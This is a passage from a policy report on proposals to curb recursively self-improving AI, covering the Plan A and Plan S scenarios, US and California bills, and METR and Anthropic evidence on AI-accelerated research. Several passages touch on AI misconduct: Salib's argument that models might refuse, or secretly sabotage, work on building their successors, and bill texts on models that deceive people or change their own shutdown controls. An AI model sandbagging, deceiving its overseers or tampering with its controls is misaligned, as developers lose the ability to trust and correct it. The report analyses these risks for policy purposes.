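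Growth on this scale is the most disputed part of the scenario. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, seriously doubts that 50% growth in a single year is realistic. If he is right, the caps would never bind, permits would cost almost nothing, and the dividend would need another source of funding. The ceiling on AI would still make sense, because it does not depend on how fast the economy grows.

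### Publishing the research

Plan A's second main instrument is total research transparency. Companies would train models and run experiments only in research data centres, which would log everything. Anyone could read the code, the results and the written reasoning of the AI systems, or rent chips there and experiment on a half-trained model. The weights and some of the training data would stay secret, because a leaked model would help covert projects and criminals. Customers' requests would run in separate data centres, which would not publish them.

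The authors expect mandatory publication of training methods to weaken the incentive to race. A company that discovers a better method today can keep it secret and pull ahead. If it had to publish the method at once, competitors could copy it, and being first would be worth less.

Their example concerns the way models reason. Many current systems write out intermediate steps in words, which lets people check them for signs of bad intent. A system that reasoned in raw numbers might be more capable but would be much harder to check. Each company has a reason to work on such systems in case a rival builds one first. Under full transparency, a company would see any rival's attempt and would have to share any advantage it gained from its own.

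Publication would not remove the incentive entirely, because the first company to use a method would still have a head start. Openness has also often sped AI up. For example, Google's researchers published the transformer, and the whole industry built on it. Plan A therefore has regulators limit algorithmic progress directly, with transparency as a backup.

Openness would also help cheats. The authors roughly guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak from the research sites, compared with 47% if auditors released only redacted reports and 14% if researchers had to live sealed inside. They accept the higher leakage because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. Under the closed arrangements, officials would depend on advice from a small circle of experts, many employed by the companies being regulated. Public records would also make it much harder for a company or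 government to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

### The near-complete shutdown

The second choice, Plan S, is a halt much like MIRI's: governments ban new models and research into better algorithms, while current models keep running. Because chips move from training to inference, the amount of AI available to users roughly doubles. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress falls to a tenth of its former speed or less. Even then, Kokotajlo expects existing models to change society over twenty years about as much as the internet did.

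The authors say Plan S might be better than Plan A, but they rank it lower because they expect any such agreement to break down eventually. Under Plan S's halt, researchers could study only today's models, so a renewed race would begin with less knowledge of how to make stronger ones safe. Under Plan A, researchers would have had years of help from better systems.

Plan S is simpler because officials have to enforce only one prohibition. Plan A requires them to judge, year after year, whether the next increase in capability is safe, and a single bad judgement could be fatal. The choice depends largely on how long an agreement between the United States and China could last and how well regulators could tell a sound safety case from a poor one. The authors prefer Plan A, which is reasonable if the agreement is fragile and the regulators are good. These conditions are in tension, since governments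 that keep judging wisely under pressure could probably also keep a promise.

### The authors' own odds

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. A comparison published with the scenario gives 3–15% for Plan A itself. The same comparison covers three other courses:

- Plan B: the United States sabotages Chinese AI and spends the time gained on safety.
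- Plan C: it slows down only as far as its lead over China allows.
- Plan D: the race continues at nearly full speed.

According to Hamamoto, the first two columns of figures are median estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, for each course if governments attempted it from early 2029. The last column shows the range among five authors.

| Course | AI takeover avoided | Great future | Chance that it happens |
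|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Plan B | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Plan C, with regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Plan C, companies alone | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Plan D | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. How much better depends on how dangerous the race is, and the authors disagree widely about that. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D at 10%, while his co-author Ryan Greenblatt puts it at 55%.

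Even success would leave a large risk. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A would be about 15%, and compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. In the published comparison, even the most optimistic author estimates a 19% chance of an AI takeover.

### Whether governments could carry it out

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that fear does not give a government abilities it lacks. China can direct companies, land and electricity towards a goal, but is poorly suited to disclosing information truthfully or accepting outside limits on the Communist Party. The United States has stronger legal institutions and technical expertise, but private companies own its laboratories, Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. In the scenario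 he criticises, each country suddenly acquires the other's strengths. He concedes that public research records would help officials understand what they regulate, but argues that the records would not give them legal authority over it.

The authors have since moved towards a plan that relies less on diplomacy. In August 2026 they proposed that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One option would reserve minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety research. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. In September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies use about half their compute for AI research, and suggested cutting this to around 10%. He argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese developers learn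 so much from American models. Ordinary legislation could impose these measures, which answers part of Friedman's objection but does not show that China would open its data centres.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that a frightened American government might instead take over the AI companies. Laws such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, already give it much of the power to do so. The authors told another critic that Plan A does not propose nationalisation and that transparency would let the public see how the government uses the powers it has.

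The timetable may be the weakest part. In the scenario, the deal starts in 2029, a year before AI can automate coding. Kokotajlo himself estimates a 50% chance that AI will automate all AI research by the end of 2028. If that happens, governments following the scenario's schedule would begin too late, and covert projects could start from much stronger models.

### Dividing the caps

Equal growth preserves the balance of power, so the initial shares matter a great deal, and each obvious rule for setting them favours someone. Caps based on current holdings would lock in America's lead in computing power and China's lead in industrial robots. Equal caps per person would give China about four times the American allowance. The scenario's division gives each American about seven times as much as each Chinese citizen. The 45% left for other countries goes mainly to nuclear powers and to those with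 data centres or chip factories. Even the definition of a robot would affect who gets permits worth billions of dollars.

Friedman sees the same conflict in the whole bargain. Plan A would publish American methods and give Chinese companies time to catch up, which makes it appealing to China but might also lead Washington to refuse. A deal that protected America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Being able to check compliance through inspections would not make the terms acceptable. He also doubts that other countries would join as readily as they do in the story. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage over the chip supply and would want something in return. The scenario's examples of countries that would share the remaining 45% include Taiwan and South Korea but not the Netherlands, where a single company makes the machines needed to print the most advanced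 chips.

He recommends starting smaller, with crisis hotlines, notifications, limited access to civilian data centres and some relief from export controls. These measures would be easier to agree on, but none would stop automated AI research.

### Who settles disputes

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another review, doubts that Plan A is a deal in the usual sense. It points out that the scenario describes inspections and retaliation in detail but contains almost no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while in use. American regulators think this too dangerous, because nobody could test such a model fully before release. Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

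The reviewer objects that agreements normally exist to replace such contests with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was meant to do. Both countries would want to know how they would settle disputes before making their economies vulnerable to each other. Any tie-breaking vote that suited one would probably alarm the other.

One author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. Even without one, he argued, informed bargaining would improve on today's race. He may be right about the result, but the objection also concerns whether governments would sign. A consensus rule like MIRI's would not fill the gap, because either power could block a decision.

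The reviewer is also unsure that China would see a need for the deal. It trails the United States by perhaps eight months in AI but leads in batteries, electricity, robots and much else, and its leaders may not believe that a short delay in one technology could ruin them. The author conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but added that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to sign.

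The last dispute concerns privacy. Monitored data centres would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask of AI, at a time when business, politics and private life depend on it. Plan A allows some systems to delete requests immediately, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* calculates that only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would have full deletion and 100 million would have partial guarantees, while 100 billion would have none. The plan would also ban new advanced models that anyone could download and run on their own machines. The author replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except Plan S, and that Plan A would still work tolerably with far more private computing and without the ban. That concession is useful, but it does not answer the reviewer's main point, which is that the deal gives each government strong reasons to keep its promises to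 the other but no comparable reason to keep its promises to its own citizens.

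## Legal texts that would ban self-improving AI

MIRI's ceiling and Plan A both depend on a deal between the United States and China. A legislature can act sooner, because it can regulate companies in its own territory without a rival country's consent. Between September and December 2026, members of Congress and the California legislature proposed several laws against AI that builds better AI.

### The Sanders–Casar Act

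Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, a word the bill defines more broadly than most writers do. According to Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if it meets either of two tests:

- It shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks.
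- It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

MIRI's draft relies only on something close to the disempowerment test. The human-performance test is much easier to meet, since a system can match people at many tasks without far surpassing them at any. The Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". A ban on systems that "match" human ability would permanently outlaw a system as good as a competent professional in many fields. The phrase about easy modification covers models trained to refuse dangerous requests, because further training can remove the refusals.

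The Act's second, wider ban bears on self-improvement. It covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading in a libertarian magazine, counts six such traits, the first being "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more, which are helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The ban would prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of these traits, and using it only inside the company would count as deployment. The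 bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

Work on the most advanced systems would also stop until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before any public release. The department would monitor leading systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad. A person who broke or tried to evade the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution.

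The pause ends when the rules are in place, but the ban on superintelligence has no condition for relaxing it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes a permanent ban that binds only one country. He wants a federal agency and could accept a pause of several years.

Read literally, the precursor list would also leave the department little to approve after the pause, because a general-purpose model good enough to be worth licensing can probably deceive someone or speed up AI research. The department could order a company to remove that ability, but nobody has shown how to make a model bad at AI research while keeping it good at programming.

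### Whether the Act would outlaw existing AI

Reason argues that it would, citing the sponsors' own September press release, which said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Both are listed traits. Whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research is debatable, but a system also meets the definition if it can "automate" research, with no qualifier on how much.

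The criminal penalties make this more serious because they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it. Since a model's abilities are hard to forecast, anyone who starts a large training run knows that the model might have a forbidden trait. An engineer could therefore commit the crime without wanting or expecting the model to have one.

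Reason also objects that the Act punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but laws on explosives and nuclear material also forbid possession before anyone is hurt, and waiting for harm makes little sense if the harm might be irreversible. The complaint about scope is harder to answer. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, which suggests that the sponsors did not mean to take existing assistants out of service. If so, the Act needs an exemption for models that predate it, like the one in MIRI's draft, and should replace the word "capacity" with a measurable level of research ability.

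### Khanna's bill and Casar's narrower ban

Representative Ro Khanna of California has proposed a ban aimed more directly at recursive self-improvement. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relays a CNBC report on Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act. At the end of September 2026 Khanna had shared a summary but had not introduced the bill, so its exact wording was not public. According to the summary, the bill would prohibit models that recursively improve themselves, and models that, without human involvement, change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

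The agency would license the training and deployment of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and independent auditors inside each company would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards, activity logs or emergency shutdown switches, or who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system, would face criminal charges. Knowledge is much harder to prove than recklessness, the standard in the Sanders–Casar Act, and requiring it would protect an engineer whose model turned out stronger than anyone expected. Khanna's summary also includes a way out of the ban, although the agency could make the ban permanent by never approving anything.

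Casar has since moved towards a narrower ban. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", using the usual abbreviation for recursive self-improvement, and a few days later he told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the next Congress. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed back to the September Act. The Act bans an ability and does not define the process of self-improvement, so it remains unclear how the new bill would define it. A skinny bill that copied only the research trait would be shorter but would outlaw the same models.

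### California's bills

The most detailed text comes from California, where lawmakers introduced a group of AI bills on 7 December 2026. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The moratorium is presumably SB 11, which Mowshowitz's commentary on the bills, *RTFB* (2026), describes as an outright moratorium.

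AB 1 is milder and would still let companies pursue recursive self-improvement, but under scrutiny. It would strengthen SB 53, an existing state law that requires large developers to document catastrophic risks and their precautions against them. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would place outside evaluators inside the companies, add real enforcement, and classify recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

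SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would slow the research directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain its two main rules, which would take effect on 1 April 2027:

- A cap on research compute: a developer could use only a fixed percentage of its computing power for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- A deployment lag: for a set period after the last change to a model's weights, the developer could test it, sell access to it and use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate frontier research.

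The cap applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the lag blank. From July 2027, a state office could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. Civil penalties include court orders and daily fines of up to $1 million or a share of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves that share blank too.

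Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support the bill and think that, quite optimistically, it might gain a year. A federal law could cancel it first. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, not yet introduced, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

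Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports a British bill to ban superintelligent AI. Like the main ban in the Sanders–Casar Act, the bill targets superintelligent AI itself, whereas SB 27 restricts the work that leads to it.

### Four ways to write the rule

A law can forbid an outcome (a system reaching a certain capability), a process (AI designing AI), or an input (using more than a certain share of compute for research). It can also require a person to approve each step. Three cases show how much this choice matters.

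AI can help build AI with varying degrees of human involvement. In one case, engineers at an AI company use a coding assistant to write and fix the software that trains models, and they review its work. In a second, an automated search invents changes to a training method, tests each on a small model and keeps the ones that help, while people set the goal and the budget. In a third, a model receives chips and an instruction to build something better, then prepares the data, runs the training and tests its successor.

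| Rule | Coding assistant | Automated search | Model that trains its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: no system able to automate AI research | Banned, along with every other use of the same model | Banned if "automate" covers part of the work | Banned, but only detectable after training |
| Process: no AI designing AI | Depends on how much help counts as designing | Probably banned, though people still train the final model | Banned, unless staff keep a token part |
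| Input: at most 20% of compute for research | Allowed within the budget | Allowed within the budget | Allowed within the budget |
| Human role: a person approves each step | Allowed | Allowed or unworkable, depending on what a step is | Allowed if someone signs |

An outcome rule covers too much because a model keeps its abilities wherever people use it. The model that writes training software for an AI company may also write payroll software for a bank, and a ban on the ability would take it away from both. The rule can also cover tools that are hardly intelligent. For years, developers have automated a piece of AI research with simple programs that try thousands of training settings and keep the best one. The rule is right to cover the self-training model, but it applies late, because the company learns what the model can do only by testing it, when it already has the model.

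The breadth of a process rule depends on the word "designing". If any contribution by AI counts, the rule bans coding assistants and ends current practice throughout the industry. If the rule covers only AI development without people, a company can continue by keeping one employee involved. A threshold between the two would be hard to maintain. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic would have exceeded a legal limit of 25% within those five months. Companies could also divide the work, so that one firm's AI found a better method and another firm's staff applied it.

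A rule that limits inputs such as compute avoids the need to determine whether people or AI did the research. Kokotajlo told senators that leading companies spend about half their compute on AI research, so a cap of 20% would at first cut research compute by three-fifths. An inspector would only need to know how many chips were used for each purpose. But the cap would limit all AI research, including experiments that people design without AI help, and it would not forbid a model from training its successor. A company with a million H100-equivalents could still use 200,000 of them for research. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in three months, enough for several training runs of 10^26 operations. Once the company had two and a half times as many chips in total, it could use as many for research as it did before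 the law.

Another weakness in SB 27's version, according to Lifland and colleagues, is that each developer may choose how to measure its operations. A company with several kinds of chip can therefore pick the method and allocation that make its research share look smallest. Independent checks of the reported figures would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect.

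A rule that a person must approve each step suits the coding assistant, whose users already review its work. For the automated search, the workload depends on what counts as a step. If each of 10,000 experiments is a step and each approval takes one minute, the approvals take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. If the whole batch is one step, a single signature covers it. A single signature could also authorise a model to train its successor, even if the person signing could not follow the plan. Inspectors can confirm from records that someone approved a step, but they cannot easily establish that the person understood it. The rule would still slow research somewhat if each approval took a significant amount of time.

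SB 27's deployment lag combines features of the process and input rules, and it deals with the three cases better than any of the four. The coding assistant and the search stay legal as long as they run on an older model. Customers would get a new model at once, but it could not help build its successor until the waiting period ended. With a nine-month lag, for instance, each round of improvement would take at least nine months.

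The bill as introduced undermines this by exempting models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. The company in the example could train a model of that size in about 35 hours on its research chips alone. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are already improving fast enough for a new model below this threshold to outperform the larger, older models that a lag of several months would permit. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also worry that start-ups could do the research with the newest models, without a lag, and that the results would reach the large developers.

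If those gaps were closed, a lag combined with a cap would be the most workable of these rules. But it would only slow self-improvement, so anyone who thinks one unsupervised round could be fatal would also want Khanna's ban.

### Doubts about writing standards now

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an early 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball opposed imposing safety standards at that time. He accepted that automated research was under way and considered both a modest speed-up and an intelligence explosion realistic possibilities. But he argued that officials could not design good standards and that trying would probably make companies' practices worse. He also argued that more advanced AI would change which standards are possible and desirable, so rules written early would soon be out of date.

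Ball proposes instead to check whether companies do what they say. SB 53 and a similar New York law require developers to disclose their safety policies, but neither provides for anyone to verify compliance. Ball compares this to requiring companies to publish accounts without auditors. Within a day of OpenAI's release of a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, an advocacy group accused the company of breaking SB 53, and no trusted body existed to settle the dispute. He wants private organisations, under federal oversight, to verify companies' claims and report on how automated research affects the economy and national security. An insurer could require such checks before covering a developer. He also warns that companies might capture their auditors, fees might keep out new firms, or the checks might become a formality.

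The drafting problems above support part of Ball's case. The Sanders–Casar Act covers models its sponsors seem not to have had in mind, and SB 27's own supporters found a large loophole within two days. However, they also proposed a fix, and public drafts are meant to invite such corrections. Ball advises waiting, but in his most dramatic scenario AI goes from automated research to superintelligence in between a few months and two years, and a legislature that waited for better knowledge could easily miss that period. His proposal for verification is useful whether or not legislatures wait, since none of the four rules can work unless outsiders can see what a company's models are doing. If a ban is passed, his argument supports giving it an expiry date and limits that officials can adjust, rather than permanent definitions.

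### Whether AI would improve itself unprompted

Most arguments for a ban assume that a sufficiently capable AI would try to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes this. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a more capable successor threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that advanced AI threatens people. (He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.)

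In his example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a stronger system to collect steel. The new system starts dismantling the computers that the first AI runs on, because they contain steel. Giving the new system the same goal may not help. If each system's goal counts only the clips it makes itself, the first AI has built a stronger competitor for the same metal.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor with its own goals. An AI that could improve itself would go ahead if it did not see the danger, but would stop if it saw the danger and could not yet solve alignment. He thinks the second case is more likely, because human-level intelligence has been enough to recognise the problem but not to solve it.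 An arms race might still push individual AIs to improve themselves, but he cites work in game theory suggesting that AIs could cooperate to prevent this more easily than people can. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

That condition limits how far the argument applies to the present debate. Companies now direct their models to do AI research, and the models do it. A reluctance to build successors would matter only if models acted on it, by refusing or by secretly doing the work badly. Secret sabotage would slow self-improvement, but it would also mean that developers had lost control of their systems in another way. If Salib is right, Khanna's clause on models that alter themselves unprompted addresses a rarer danger than it seems to, and a law should concentrate on what companies order their models to do.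 Salib does not argue against regulation, but he wants more of it aimed at dangers that require no self-improvement, such as hacking, deception and help with biological weapons.

### Preparing without a ban

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the government to prepare to slow automated AI research without yet deciding to do so. Its proposals respond to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP finds the word "pace" too vague for policy and defines it conditionally. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that work to serving customers, building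 applications, or making further automation safer.

IFP recommends 23 measures in the meantime. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, protect whistleblowers, and give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. The Center and the industry would jointly develop verification technology, including a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully check. Other measures would strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, tighten export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and use talks with China to draft joint guidelines.

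Five criteria guide the selection. A measure should focus on serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be worth having even if the risks prove small. It should not disadvantage cautious companies or countries, or create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. The Sanders–Casar Act does badly by these standards because it would withdraw models already in use and bind American companies before foreign ones. SB 27 does better than its reputation as the aggressive bill suggests. Its lag does not affect customers' access, and its cap shifts compute from research towards customers, as IFP wants. The main difference is that SB 27 would apply from a fixed date, whereas IFP would wait for evidence that a threshold had been crossed.

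IFP fears that a government without a plan would react to a crisis with crude measures, and gives a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. That is a good reason to start work on verification and thresholds now, and a legislature that wanted a ban would need both anyway. But some of IFP's other measures, such as faster construction of data centres and power plants, would give American companies more compute for the research that IFP may later want to slow.

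The conditional approach also postpones the hardest drafting problem, where to set the threshold, and IFP asks how long policymakers have. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, with their own medians later that year. On that timetable, even SB 27's start in April could come too late, and a threshold that experts had yet to define would be useless. If full automation is five or ten years away, IFP's order of work is better, because lawmakers could write a rule after seeing which kinds of automated research proved dangerous.

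## What has been observed inside AI companies

A ban on self-improvement would have to cover work done inside a few companies, mostly out of public view. The most detailed evidence about that work concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which published its own figures in June 2026 and then let outside evaluators examine its internal data.

### Code, experiments and judgement

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure covers only lines that reached production and that the company could trace to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the tracking has gaps and ordinary software automatically generates some of the remaining lines. Company leaders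 have put the share at 90% or more, but their figures include scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures how much code was written but not how good it was. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests leading AI models, calculated that coding agents had still more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller.

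Claude has also become good at experiments with a fixed goal. For each new model, Anthropic supplies code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In a more open-ended test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

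People still matter most for their judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that a model can often catch a researcher's mistake, which is useful but far short of being able to run a research team.

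The company concluded that it had not reached recursive self-improvement. People now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, so the work that humans still do slows down the rest.

### METR's measurement of the pace

From August to October 2026, METR tried to measure how much all this had sped up Anthropic's progress. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the findings. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that it neither requested nor received access to try them.

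Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

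Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that once unreleased internal models are on the chart, one can no longer argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is possible only with the public models alone.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's contribution.

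Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence because it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

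### Why twelvefold and twofold can both be true

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this estimate could be consistent with a mere doubling of progress, although the two appear to conflict. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity.

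A model's capabilities depend on training compute as well as methods. Suppose that in a normal year compute triples and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. If compute only triples in that year, better methods have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of improvement in methods.

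Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery grows only with the square root of labour, and tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she first puts the labour needed at four to nine times the original amount, then raises it to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

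The closeness of the two figures, ten and twelve, is suggestive but weak evidence. One comes from a poll in which staff voted with emoji, and the other depends heavily on how much experiments matter relative to labour. The calculation is more useful as a warning to regulators, because it shows that a company can multiply its researchers' speed several times over before its overall progress doubles. A rule triggered by that doubling will therefore apply late.

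### Longer tasks

METR also tests public models from many developers. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. By 20 November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested, and they were improving on work that is harder to score.

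Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can mark answers in these fields, so developers can train models on them intensively. Another benchmark, WeirdML V2, shows no similar acceleration, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Progress may be slower on problems with no quick test of success, such as deciding which experiments should get a month of computing time on a company's chips.

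### Why none of this shows a closed loop

None of the three main measurements tests whether the loop of recursive self-improvement has closed, with AI building its successors largely unaided.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it measures | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code share | Over 80% in May 2026 | Who wrote the lines in production | Choose the goals and review the results |
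| Task length | Up to 27 hours | The size of a task that a model completes half the time | Set the task and define success |
| Speed of progress | About twice the earlier rate | The rise in benchmark scores over time | Direct the research that produced it |

Claude could write every line of code at Anthropic while people still decided what to build. A model could complete a month-long task that someone else specified and still be unable to choose a good task itself. A company could double its pace by using AI as a tool, or by hiring well and buying more chips for experiments. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

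A doubled rate does not amount to an explosion either, since a useful tool could raise the pace once and then no further. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the bottleneck analysis is among the material Anthropic withheld.

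### A threshold that the company judges for itself

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a trigger for automated AI research that is met in either of two cases. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is that the company comes to "observe or expect" twice the fastest sustained rate of progress it had achieved without much help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

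The second test caused much confusion in 2026. In August the company's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might well be higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in that version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

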